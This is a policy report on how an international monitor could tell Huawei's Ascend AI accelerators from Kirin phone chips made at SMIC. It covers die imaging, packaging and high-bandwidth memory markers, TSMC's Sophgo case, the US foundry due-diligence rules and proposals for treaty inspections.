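Electron microscopes can show individual transistors and wires, but only on an exposed surface. *SoK* (Karadağ, Klix and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware, describes the usual procedure. Analysts cut through one sample to learn the thickness and material of each layer. They then strip a second sample layer by layer with chemicals, polishing or an ion beam, stopping each time before they damage the layer below. The microscope photographs each layer in small overlapping tiles. Software then joins the tiles, lines up the layers and traces the wires to produce a netlist, a description of every logic gate and its connections.

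A monitor who only wanted to recognise an accelerator could stop long before reconstructing the netlist. Without stripping all the wiring, the monitor could remove the silicon from the back to expose the lowest layer of the circuit, where the arrangement of the blocks is visible.

The procedure destroys the die, but it need not cost the producer any money, because the inspector could use dies that failed their electrical test. These normally have the same layout as dies that passed, and large dies fail often. The inspector could choose a few rejects from each design after dicing, provided that the factory's records linked each one to its wafer.

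### Matching a chip to its design file

If Huawei declared a layout, a laboratory could compare it with a sampled die. The best public test of such a comparison is in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), which used four real chips made on processes from 90nm to 28nm. One group altered copies of the design files so that each chip differed from its file in ten places. In four places the chip had a logic cell where the file showed filler, and in the other six it had a different cell from the one in the file. A second group looked for the differences by milling and etching away the silicon, photographing the chips with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the altered files.

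| Process | Logic cells | Area imaged | Imaging time | Differences found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90nm | 453,850 | 2.09 mm² | 34 hours | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65nm | 571,060 | 1.85 mm² | 23 hours | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40nm | 917,819 | 1.05 mm² | 53 hours | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28nm | 1,467,851 | 0.96 mm² | 36 hours | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The group found 37 of 40 differences among 3.4 million cells. The three it missed were all replaced cells on the 28nm chip. About one cell in 4,100 on that chip set off a false alarm. Dust and debris caused some of the false alarms.

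A later analysis of the same images, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, identified each cell by the positions of its vias, the vertical connections between layers. It found all 24 replaced cells and, at 28nm, cut false alarms in the search for them from 343 to 91. At 65nm, however, false alarms rose from 6 to more than 5,000 because the software mistook bright specks for vias. The analysis also found five pairs of cells in the 28nm library with different functions but identical via patterns, so this method could not detect a swap within a pair, even with better images. The paper predicts that this problem will be worse on smaller processes.

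None of this would scale to a full accelerator. At the speed achieved on the 28nm chip, one microscope would need almost three years to photograph a 910C die. The original method would produce around 250,000 false alarms on that die even at the 28nm chip's cell density, and a 7nm die has far more cells per square millimetre.

But those experiments looked for a handful of changed cells, as a saboteur might make. A monitor would be looking for a different product, and a phone processor and an accelerator differ almost everywhere. The laboratory could compare a few small patches, chosen at random, with the declared layout. If a fraction *f* of the die's area differs from the declaration, the chance that *n* patches all miss it is

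*(1 − f)ⁿ*

If half the die differs, five patches will miss the difference about 3 per cent of the time. If only a tenth differs, the laboratory needs 29 patches to bring the chance of a miss below 5 per cent. At the 28nm imaging speed, five patches of one square millimetre would take about eight days to image, and smaller patches would be quicker. False alarms matter much less, because a patch with one wrong cell in thousands is easy to tell from one where most cells are wrong.

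The comparison shows only that the die matches its declaration. Someone still has to examine the declared layout to decide whether it describes an accelerator.

### What has not been shown at 7nm

SMIC's 7nm-class chips use fin-shaped transistors, which the industry adopted at around 22nm. In a survey of peer-reviewed work, Karadağ and colleagues found only four publications on reverse engineering such chips, and they conclude that nobody can properly verify chips from current processes. Commercial laboratories are further ahead, as the labelled photographs and cross-sections of the Kirin 9030 show, but they don't publish how often they miss a difference or raise a false alarm.

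X-rays have produced very sharp images of 7nm circuits, but only of tiny pieces. The Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record* reports a resolution of 4 nanometres on a commercial chip. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers detail revolutionary new X-ray tech for seeing inside computer chips* identifies the chips imaged in this line of work as AMD processors made on TSMC's 7nm process. For the 4-nanometre experiment, researchers had to cut a sample less than 5 micrometres across out of the chip. Fattaruso's *Imaging advance enables 3D maps of the smallest microchips* reports that collecting the data took 40 hours, which an upgraded X-ray source could in theory reduce to one.

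Larger samples are possible at lower resolution. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* reports a 12.5-hour scan of a piece of a 16nm chip measuring 25 by 93 micrometres. One step of the image reconstruction took eight graphics processors another 15 days. Scanning a whole 910C die at that speed would take about 400 years. Commercial X-ray machines are more practical but typically resolve only 300 nanometres to 1 micrometre, according to *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026). That is too coarse to show 7nm transistors, though it may be fine enough to outline an AI core.

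No published study appears to have tested whether people can sort unlabelled 7nm dies into accelerators and other chips. A laboratory could run such a test on chips already on sale by photographing them through the back in infrared and having inspectors sort the images without knowing which chip is which. The set would have to include server processors, graphics chips and a chip like the Ascend 610, because telling a 910C from a Kirin would be too easy to show much.

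## Does packaging reveal which dies became AI accelerators?

An Ascend die can't run an AI model until a packaging plant has joined it to memory and mounted it on a base that fits a server board. The finished accelerator looks very different from a finished phone processor, so a monitor could tell the two apart far more easily as packages than as wafers. Working out SMIC's wafer output from the packages is harder.

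### How the two packages are built

In a Kirin 9030 package, the die sits face down on a substrate, and solder bumps connect the two. Above the die, Ahmad and Wagner found a thin organic wiring layer that carries signals from the memory around the processor's edges. The memory sits on top of that layer in its own package, which holds eight DRAM dies in two stacks. Solder balls under the substrate connect everything to the phone's circuit board.

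Apart from the dies, the whole structure is organic laminate with copper wiring, and there is no silicon interposer. Ahmad and Wagner explain that an organic package expands with heat at nearly the same rate as the circuit board, which reduces warping, and that a phone chip doesn't need the bandwidth a silicon interposer would provide. Huawei's cheaper phones have a similar arrangement. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 8020* (2025) describes memory stacked on top of the processor in the Nova 14 Pro.

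The Ascend 910C has its memory beside the logic. Patel and colleagues calculate that 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory are enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, or eight stacks for each pair of logic dies. The layers underneath probably follow the usual pattern, which Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips* describes for a generic accelerator. In that pattern, tiny solder bumps join the logic dies and memory stacks to a silicon interposer, larger bumps join the interposer to a substrate, and solder balls join the substrate to the circuit board.

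HBM needs the interposer because it has so many connections. If each stack in the 910C has 1,024 data lines, like the memory interfaces on the original Ascend 910, eight stacks have 8,192. According to Silicon Almanac, the wires on a circuit board are too wide and too far apart to connect even one HBM stack.

| | Kirin 9030 | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | One die of 140 mm² | Two dies of about 665 mm² each |
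| Memory | Eight phone DRAM dies, above the processor | Eight HBM stacks, beside the logic |
| Layer joining logic and memory | Organic | Silicon interposer, probably |
| Power | About 10 watts | Hundreds of watts |

An inspector could tell the packages apart without opening them. Ahmad and Wagner used an X-ray scan to measure the memory dies inside a phone package, and a similar scan should show how many large dies an accelerator contains.

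### What does a packaging plant need for each?

Packaging a phone chip or an AI accelerator requires saws, machines that place dies on bumps, ovens to melt the solder and resin to fill the gaps. The accelerator also needs an interposer, which a factory makes on separate silicon wafers by etching deep holes, filling them with copper and thinning the wafer from the back. The 910C's two logic dies together cover 1,330 square millimetres, well over the 858 square millimetres that a single exposure can cover, so an interposer under both would have to combine several exposures.

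Testing AI accelerators differs from testing phone chips mainly in power and in how much a failure can destroy. The Ascend 950PR that Shan and Patel benchmarked reported 203 watts at idle, about 20 times what a phone processor draws, so the test stations need much stronger power supplies and cooling. A bad joint in a 910C can ruin two large dies and eight memory stacks, so the plant has good reason to test every part before assembly.

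A monitor could roughly check accelerator output by tracking deliveries of interposers and HBM and counting high-power test stations. But the monitor couldn't identify the product from these figures, since server and graphics chips can use much of the same equipment.

### Who packages Huawei's chips?

There seems to be no reliable public record of which company packages the Kirin or the Ascend. Epoch AI names JCET, Tongfu and Huatian as Chinese firms with decades of packaging experience, but does not link them to a particular Huawei chip. Patel and colleagues report that JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack HBM for the memory maker CXMT, which is also setting up its own HBM packaging subsidiaries in Shanghai. They add that Huawei wants to bring packaging in-house.

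A monitor couldn't classify packages by the plant they came from. A company that stacks HBM may also package phone chips, and Huawei could move the work to a plant that nobody is watching.

### From packages back to wafers

A count at the plant's exit shows how many accelerators the plant finished. It leaves out packages that failed, dies still in storage and wafers that SMIC scrapped.

If a monitor counts 100,000 finished Ascend 950s, it can estimate how many wafers they required by first adding the packages that failed. Epoch AI assumes that 80 per cent of earlier Ascends survived packaging, close to the 75 per cent that CSIS's sources gave for the 910C. The 950's rate is unknown, so the table uses 90, 80 and 70 per cent. Each package takes two computing dies, so the number of wafers is twice the number of packages divided by the number of good dies per wafer. The table calculates good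 dies per wafer at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 defects per square centimetre.

| | Best case | Middle case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Packages started | 111,000 | 125,000 | 143,000 |
| Working dies used | 222,000 | 250,000 | 286,000 |
| Good dies per wafer | 96 | 64 | 43 |
| Wafers | 2,300 | 3,900 | 6,600 |

Even with an exact count of accelerators, the monitor's highest estimate of the wafers used is almost three times the lowest, mainly because the wafer yield is uncertain. If the monitor knew that exactly 80 per cent of packages worked, the range would still be 2,600 to 5,800 wafers. If it knew instead that SMIC got 64 good dies from each wafer, the range would shrink to between 3,500 and 4,500. SMIC's wafer test results would therefore be more useful to the monitor than the packager's failure rate.

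The count of accelerators gives a firm minimum for the number of dies produced. Even with no failures, 100,000 accelerators need 200,000 computing dies, or about 1,400 wafers. Some foundry must have made at least that many, though not necessarily SMIC, and perhaps not recently. The count doesn't give a maximum, because any number of additional dies could be in storage.

The number of dies per package also needs checking, and Shan and Patel show how a chip's owner can do this in software. They timed memory reads from every core in a 950PR and found that the cores fell into two groups with different timing patterns, one for each computing die. The method would miss a die without cores, such as an input-output die.

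They also found many variants of the 950, with different core counts, memory stack heights and cache sizes, although some may exist only for testing. Huawei pairs weaker computing dies with weaker memory and sells the result as a lower-end model. To estimate computing power from the number of packages, a monitor would have to record the exact variant of each one.

### Is high-bandwidth memory a reliable marker?

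The Kirin 9030 has no HBM and the 910C has eight stacks, so a monitor might count every package that contains HBM as an accelerator. It could also count the HBM stacks.

Epoch AI estimates 910C production from Huawei's memory supply. It assumes that Huawei received 80 per cent of the about 13 million 16-gigabyte memory stacks that China had accumulated by the end of 2024. It then subtracts the memory in the 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs it thinks Huawei built by the end of 2025, allowing for packages that failed. The remainder is enough for 280,000 more 910Cs, and smuggled memory raises the total for 2026 to 430,000.

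This method does not depend on wafer yield, but it subtracts one large uncertain number from another. If Huawei received 90 per cent of the stockpile instead of 80, the remainder would be enough for 410,000 910Cs. If only 75 per cent of packages worked, the remainder would be enough for 215,000.

The Ascend 950PR is a bigger problem because it may not use HBM. Epoch AI thinks its memory is probably closer to LPDDR, the low-power DRAM found in phones. At the start of 2026, when the chip was already in mass production, CXMT was making plenty of LPDDR but too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of accelerators. A purported image of the 950PR also shows what look like memory modules too far from the computing dies to be HBM. Epoch AI does not rule out that CXMT designed a custom or hybrid form of HBM for Huawei.

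A rule that identifies accelerators by their HBM would miss 750,000 of the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects for 2026 if those chips' memory isn't HBM. They would account for about 43 per cent of Huawei's computing power, based on Epoch AI's conversion into Nvidia H100 equivalents.

Huawei calls the memory HBM. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* (2025) reports that the company promised in-house HBM for the 950PR, and TrendForce identifies it as HiBL 1.0, a cheaper alternative to the most advanced standard HBM. In October 2026 Shan and Patel also described the chip as having 128 gigabytes of HBM, and Huawei's monitoring software lists the memory as HBM. But their published tests ran in software, and the label could be a marketing term or a leftover from earlier Ascend chips.

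Several kinds of memory could provide the chip's bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, so that figure doesn't show which kind it uses. Four memory stacks as fast as those in the 910C would provide exactly that bandwidth, though each would have to hold 32 gigabytes instead of 16. About 1,330 data lines running at the speed of the Kirin 9030's phone memory would also provide it. Epoch AI notes that an Nvidia workstation card reaches the same figure with graphics memory.

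Nobody appears to have published a physical teardown of the 950PR. Cutting through one of its memory modules would show whether the DRAM dies are stacked and connected by vertical copper vias, as in HBM, and whether a silicon interposer lies underneath. Until someone does this, Epoch AI's view is plausible but unconfirmed.

Accelerators without standard HBM are also appearing outside China. Lapedus's *AMD, Qualcomm Debut New Packaging Technologies* describes a Qualcomm design that places stacked LPDDR beside an AI chip. Identifying accelerators by their silicon interposers instead would have a similar weakness. The standards body JEDEC is close to finishing a version of HBM that mounts directly on an organic substrate, according to Electronic Design's *HBM4 and SPHBM4*.

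A safer rule would count every package that contains a declared accelerator die, whatever memory sits beside it. This rule would cover both versions of the 950. The monitor would need to learn which die went into each package, either from the plant's records or by opening a sample of packages.

### Dies made in one quarter and packaged in another

Dies can stay in a die bank for a long time before packaging. Huawei's stock of TSMC dies dates from 2024, according to Epoch AI, so some 910Cs finished in 2026 may contain two-year-old dies.

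Memory shortages can create very large stocks of unpackaged dies. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues forecast that Huawei could build about 300,000 910Cs in 2026 with domestic HBM alone, while logic capacity would be enough for more than 5 million. If the foundries made all those dies anyway, only about 6 per cent would end up in finished packages.

The invented example below uses the middle-case yields. In it, SMIC makes accelerator dies for two quarters and then switches the line to phone processors, while memory deliveries slowly increase.

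| Quarter | Accelerator wafers | Good dies made | Dies packaged | Accelerators finished | Dies left in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,700 | 300,000 | 120,000 | 48,000 | 180,000 |
| 2 | 4,700 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 80,000 | 280,000 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 280,000 | 112,000 | 0 |

The plant packages the most accelerators in the quarter when SMIC makes no accelerator wafers. A monitor who estimated accelerator wafer output from that quarter's packages would wrongly assign thousands of Kirin wafers to AI. Over the full nine months, the estimate matches actual output because no stock is waiting to be packaged at the beginning or the end.

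The stock will rarely be empty, so the monitor would have to find it and count it at the start and end of each period. Finding it could be hard because the 280,000 dies left after the second quarter would fit in about 175 ordinary 25-wafer carriers if stored as uncut wafers.

### Stacked logic and shared packaging lines

LogicFolding is Huawei's name for splitting a processor's circuits between two or more dies and bonding them face to face. It uses hybrid bonding, which joins the dies' copper pads directly, without solder. Ahmad and Wagner explain that signals can then cross from one die to the other instead of travelling along the surface, which shortens the longest wires. Stacking the dies also fits more transistors in the same footprint, which helps a company that can't buy more advanced chips.

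The Kirin 9050 Pro already uses it. Li and Ma (2026), in *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip*, report that the processor appeared on 7 September in a folding phone, the Mate XT 2. Chu (2026), in *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*, reports that only the Pro Max has the 9050 Pro in the Mate 90 series, which launched on 1 October. The Mate 90 has the Kirin 9030, which Ahmad and Wagner found is not folded. The Mate 90 Pro has a Kirin 9035, whose structure is unclear.

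The technology channel Geekerwan had a laboratory slice open a 9050 Pro. Bùi reports that the main blocks span both dies. In the fastest CPU core, for example, most of the calculating circuits are on the upper die and the caches are directly beneath them. Roughly 80,000 vertical connections run from the chip to the substrate, and the space around them takes up about 8 per cent of the lower die's usable area.

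Epoch AI does not expect a folded Ascend until 2030. Phone dies are small and run cool, so Huawei can practise on several generations of Kirin first. The 2030 date could change, since Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that Huawei has brought its next Ascends forward by several quarters.

For now, a logic die on a hybrid-bonding line in China is more likely to be part of a phone processor than an accelerator. Bonding machines are already poor evidence of what a plant makes, since the Chinese company YMTC uses hybrid bonding to make flash memory. According to Epoch AI, China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker of these machines, rose from about 27 per cent in the first half of 2025 to 45 per cent in the fourth quarter. The sales figures don't show what the buyers are bonding. AI memory may soon need the machines as well.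 *Huawei Teases Custom HBM With Twice the Data Pins* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei will present a form of HBM with five bonded layers in February 2027.

If phone chips and accelerators shared bonding lines, the equipment would be a weaker sign of which chips were being made, but the finished packages should still be easy to tell apart. A folded accelerator would be much larger than a phone chip, draw far more power and need much more memory bandwidth.

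Bonding would make the dies harder to inspect because it hides the patterned faces of both. Inspectors would do better to photograph and sample the dies before bonding.

The calculation from packages back to wafers would also become less certain. Epoch AI thinks LogicFolding depends mostly on machines that bond whole wafers, which can't avoid pairing some good dies with bad ones. If Huawei stacked two dies the size of the Ascend 950's this way, each pair of wafers would give 64 good stacks at 0.1 defects per square centimetre but 13 at 0.3. The wafer estimate would then vary by a factor of about five across that range of defect rates, compared with 2.2 now.

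## How have a foundry and US export law tried to tell these chips apart?

Foundries outside China have a legal reason to separate AI accelerators from other chips, because US export rules restrict sales of powerful accelerators to Chinese customers. TSMC failed to stop one very large sale of this kind. The US government then wrote a rule that sorts chips by manufacturing process and transistor count. In November 2026, the government stopped accepting the transistor count as proof for Chinese designers.

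### How Huawei got its dies from TSMC

TSMC once made Huawei's Ascend chips openly. The original Ascend 910 used TSMC's N7+ process, according to TechInsights' *Featured Report Analysis*. But US sanctions have barred TSMC from making chips for Huawei since September 2020, according to TechNode's *Huawei AI chip possibly made by TSMC triggering US export control investigation* (2024).

Four years later, TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die that TSMC had made. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) first reported this on 22 October, citing unnamed people familiar with the unpublished teardown. Reuters then linked the die to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. Evertiq's *Loopholes in US sanctions?* reports that Sophgo had ordered chips from TSMC that reportedly matched the one in the 910B. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*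 reports that TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied any connection with Huawei.

TSMC said it had contacted the US Commerce Department on its own initiative and knew of no investigation into itself. But Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* cites a Reuters report that TSMC made contact only after TechInsights had published its finding. If so, a laboratory that had bought an accelerator identified the chips before TSMC did. The same article raised the possibility that TSMC had made the dies before the sanctions began, but this became less likely once TSMC cut off a current customer.

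TSMC must have processed at least 36,000 wafers to make the more than 2.9 million dies that Patel and colleagues count. It is unclear whether Sophgo ordered all the dies. Industry sources in TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) say Huawei uses third parties to place orders more widely.

In January 2025 the US government added 16 companies, including Sophgo, to its Entity List, which restricts what suppliers can sell to listed companies without a licence. Fourteen of the companies were in China and two were in Singapore. The government also published new rules for foundries that month.

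### What could TSMC have noticed?

TSMC needed the design and a full set of masks to make the die, and it handled every wafer. The die was far too big for a phone processor, and anyone who looked at the layout could easily have recognised its AI cores.

TSMC also had an advantage over an outside monitor, because it had made the original Ascend 910 and could have compared Sophgo's design with it. Reuters described Sophgo's chip as closely resembling the 910, but die photographs covered by Tom's Hardware show significant differences between the 910 and the 910B. The 910B's die is larger but appears to have fewer AI cores. A search for an identical die would therefore have found nothing, though comparing individual cores might have worked if Huawei had reused their layout.

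A foundry may not be free to make such a comparison. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that writes export controls, explains in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that contracts can forbid foundries to analyse confidential material such as a design file. It adds that a chip's performance can be hard to judge from the file anyway. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* says foundries have struggled to detect customers who misstated what their chips could do.

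The contracts are a real obstacle, but the difficulty of judging performance is a weaker excuse here. TSMC could have seen that the die was full of AI cores without calculating how fast they would run, and that would have been reason enough to question the customer's figures.

### The wrong chip or the wrong customer?

Either of two checks could have stopped the sale. TSMC was not allowed to make any chip for Huawei, so identifying the real customer would have been enough, even if TSMC had mistaken the die for a phone processor. Since October 2022, US rules have also required a licence to ship chips above a certain performance level to anyone in China. If the die exceeded that limit, TSMC could have stopped the sale by recognising this, even if the real customer had been Sophgo.

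The published accounts show that TSMC missed the link to Huawei. It is unclear from them whether TSMC knew the chip was an accelerator and accepted Sophgo's description of its performance, or never examined the design.

The size of the order was a clue to the real buyer. Even Cambricon was aiming for only 500,000 AI chips in 2026, so a little-known designer that orders at least a third of 2.9 million large AI dies is probably buying for someone else.

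Patel and colleagues believe Huawei still gets server processors and network switches from TSMC because of poor screening. Only a check on the customer would stop these chips, because a test for accelerators would not flag them.

At SMIC, by contrast, the customer is known to be Huawei, and a monitor has to find out which of Huawei's chips is on the wafer.

### What does the 2025 rule require?

The Bureau of Industry and Security published its answer on 16 January 2025. Lawyers call it the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. It builds on an existing legal limit for chips, which uses a measure called total processing performance:

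*total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation*

A multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. A data-centre chip falls under the strictest controls if it scores either 4,800 or more, or at least 1,600 with at least 5.92 per square millimetre of advanced logic. The laptop Kirin described earlier, which performs 29 trillion 8-bit operations a second, scores about 230, while an Ascend 950DT scores about 8,000.

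Performance therefore separates the two kinds of chip very well, but a foundry usually knows a chip's performance only from what the customer tells it. Under earlier guidance, foundries were supposed to be suspicious of any product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. But the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limit. A customer could also order a die with just under 50 billion transistors and have another company package it into a more powerful product.

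The new rule relies on facts that a foundry or packaging company can check. These companies must presume that any logic chip made on a 16/14nm or finer process, or with non-planar transistors such as SMIC's FinFETs, is a controlled data-centre chip. This presumption initially covers a 7nm phone processor as well as an Ascend AI chip.

One way a foundry can overcome the presumption is to rely on a government-approved designer's statement of the chip's performance. The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Apple, Nvidia, Qualcomm and MediaTek. Designers based in Taiwan or certain other countries, mostly US allies, could also count as "authorised" if they had no Chinese parent company and agreed to extra reporting.

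The other two ways depend on packaging. The foundry can package the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attest that the finished package has fewer transistors than the limit. Alternatively, one of 24 approved packaging companies can attest to the transistor count. No company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China can join either list, so JCET, Tongfu and Huatian are not among the 24.

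The required reports are close to the records a monitor would want from SMIC. Every quarter, foundries must report the designer, product name and quantity for the controlled or presumed-controlled chips they sold to authorised designers. A vetting form covers the customer's identity and includes questions such as whether a freight company is the final destination or a buyer seems to be overpaying.

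### How does a foundry count the transistors?

The limit is 30 billion transistors per package. For packages without high-bandwidth memory, it rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. The text doesn't mention 2028, so read literally, the limit would fall back to 30 billion that year, which is presumably a drafting mistake.

The foundry doesn't have to count individual transistors. It can use

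*approximate count = transistor density of the process × die area*

and add up the results for all the advanced logic dies in the package. Memory doesn't count, and neither do supporting dies made on older processes with flat transistors. The density is the most that the process can fit into a square millimetre, so the result may be well above the true number. If it is still below the limit, the chip passes. In close cases the foundry can instead estimate the number from the layout file with standard design software.

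The table assumes a density of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for every chip, although some of them were made on denser processes.

| Logic in one package | Area (mm²) | Approximate transistors (billion) | Over 30 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 | 140 | 16 | No |
| One 200 mm² AI die (invented) | 200 | 23 | No |
| Two stacked phone dies, each the size of a Kirin 9030 | 280 | 32 | Yes |
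| Nvidia NVSwitch, third generation | 294 | 33 | Yes |
| Two Kunpeng 930 computing dies | 504 | 57 | Yes |
| Nvidia AD102 | 609 | 69 | Yes |
| Ascend 910B | 665 | 75 | Yes |
| Ascend 950, two computing dies | 800 | 91 | Yes |
| Ascend 910C | 1,330 | 151 | Yes |

At this density, the limit equals about 265 square millimetres of logic per package. The Kirin 9030 and the Ascend 950 differ so much in transistor count that even a large error in the density wouldn't matter. At half this density, the 950 would still have 45 billion transistors. The dispute over the 950PR's memory type makes no difference either, because the chip also exceeds the higher limits.

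Sophgo's order would have failed this test. A company based in China cannot be an approved or authorised designer, and a 665-square-millimetre die has more than 30 billion transistors at any density above about 45 million per square millimetre.

### Where the transistor limit goes wrong

The network switch, the pair of server dies and the AD102 graphics chip in the table all cross the limit, though none is an AI accelerator. A folded phone processor like the Kirin 9050 Pro might also cross it, if its two dies are each as large as the Kirin 9030. Such a chip would fall below the 35 billion limit that applies in 2027. Denser processes will cause more false alarms. At twice the assumed density, even a phone processor the size of the Kirin 9030 would have nearly 32 billion transistors.

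Small accelerators can stay below the transistor limit. The V100, Nvidia's leading data-centre accelerator of 2017, has 21.1 billion transistors. It is too slow to reach today's performance limits, so the rule classifies it correctly under the law, but a monitor using the rule to count every accelerator would miss it.

Missing a small modern accelerator would be more serious. The Ascend 950DT scores about 10 for each square millimetre of its computing dies. A single 200-square-millimetre die with the same performance density would score 2,000 in total, which is enough for a chip that dense to be controlled. It would have only 23 billion transistors, so an approved packager could truthfully attest that it was under the transistor limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers advanced AI chips below that limit very unlikely. That may have been true of the chips on sale when it wrote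 the rule, but a designer who knows the limit can keep a chip under it.

Mistaking a server chip for an AI chip matters less in export control than in a count of wafers, because a company whose server chip exceeds the threshold can become an approved designer or apply for a licence. A monitor who used the same threshold at SMIC would count every such server chip as an AI chip.

### Is the rule being enforced?

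Part of the uncertainty comes from the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up worldwide licensing for advanced AI chips. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* notes that the foundry rule came out a day later. In May 2025 the new administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. The foundry rule remained in effect, but it referred to the worldwide licence requirement that the Diffusion Rule had created. It was therefore unclear what a foundry had to do about a presumed AI chip going to a country such as Malaysia, where exports had not needed a licence before.

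Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports that a House member called on the US government to enforce the requirement that chipmakers check their customers.

Authorised designers originally had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approved status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026, to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. After that date, a designer counts as authorised only if it has applied, and only for 180 days. The agency expected the extension to produce about 20 more approved designers.

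The extension did not change the presumption or the transistor limits. It shows that officials were processing applications, which is some evidence that the rule was being applied. It doesn't show that they checked whether any foundry's attestation was true.

### What changed in November 2026?

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the Diffusion Rule but kept the presumption for foundries and made it harder to overcome. It also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts US-owned companies. The changes took effect on 19 November, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

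According to the Korean trade press article *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a transistor count from the foundry or an approved packager can no longer overcome the presumption if the designer or its ultimate parent is in China, Russia, another listed country or one of the five newly added countries. Only approved or authorised designers can still overcome it.

According to 이, the aim is to stop Chinese-owned front companies in Southeast Asia from splitting AI chips into parts below the transistor limit and ordering those parts from foundries in Korea or Taiwan. The 200-square-millimetre die in the table shows why splitting chips this way could work.

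Under the 2025 text, companies based in China can't become approved or authorised. If that still applies, a Chinese designer can no longer use the transistor count to show that its phone processor isn't an AI chip, and its foundry needs a licence to ship the processor. TSMC has reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers as a result, which threatens supplies of chips for phones, televisions and cars (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

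Industry's main objection is that the rule now holds up many harmless chips. One report describes concern in Korea about lost business, because small designers without approved status had relied on the packagers' attestations. Six of the 24 approved packagers are Korean, including Samsung. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider raising their concerns in the comment period.

Patel and colleagues had made the opposite complaint in 2025, that checks on customers were too weak to keep Huawei out of TSMC. The new rule partly addresses this, because a front company that discloses a Chinese parent gains nothing by splitting its chips. A company that hides its owner and poses as a Taiwanese or European designer could still become authorised, so the government has to find out who owns each company.

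If the pause lasts, companies such as Oppo and Xiaomi that design their own phone chips may have to switch from TSMC to SMIC, which would put more non-AI wafers on the shared lines. Phones with Qualcomm or MediaTek processors should be less affected, since both companies were on the original approved list.

### Why doesn't this work at SMIC?

The rule depends on companies that have something to lose. TSMC needs American technology and has many American customers, so a false attestation would be very risky for it. Companies that apply for approved status must also agree to on-site reviews by US officials.

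The rule also covers transfers within a country, and the US claims legal authority over many foreign chips made with American technology. In practice, though, SMIC can send Ascend dies to a Chinese packaging plant without asking the US government for permission, and American inspectors cannot enter either factory.

SMIC could not use the rule's exemptions even if it wanted to cooperate, because packaging in China doesn't qualify, no Chinese packager is on the approved list, and Huawei can't become an approved designer. The rule is meant to keep chips away from Chinese companies, so it has no procedure for a Chinese foundry to show which of its wafers carry phone processors.

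A monitor could still use the counting method, which needs only the process, the area of each die and the number of dies in a package. Teardowns can reveal all three for chips already on sale. For chips still in production, the monitor would have to get the figures from SMIC and its packagers.

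## What access would a monitor need, and how could a producer hide AI output?

Researchers who study AI agreements have proposed sending monitors into chip factories, mostly with TSMC in mind. SMIC's lines are harder to monitor because the same machines make both phone processors and AI accelerators.

### What have researchers proposed for chip factories?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley that wants governments to be able to halt AI development, has drafted a treaty for that purpose, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would have an international body track AI chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly until they reach a declared data centre. MIRI accepts that smartphone chips come from some of the same processes, but argues that the two kinds are "easily differentiated"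 because current AI chips have specialized units for multiplying matrices and a large amount of high-bandwidth memory.

That is true of most finished accelerators, though perhaps not of the Ascend 950PR, but it doesn't help distinguish wafers, because SMIC's logic wafers carry no high-bandwidth memory and Kirin phone processors also have matrix units. Elsewhere, MIRI concedes that a chip's function is hard to tell from its outward characteristics, and leaves the definitions and monitoring methods to a future annex. Both statements can be true if inspectors may look inside the chip, but the draft doesn't specify whether they may.

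MIRI's argument also relies on the supply chain being concentrated, with TSMC making about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. MIRI mentions China's emerging supply chain as a caveat, but a version of the treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It makes the same argument without that caveat.

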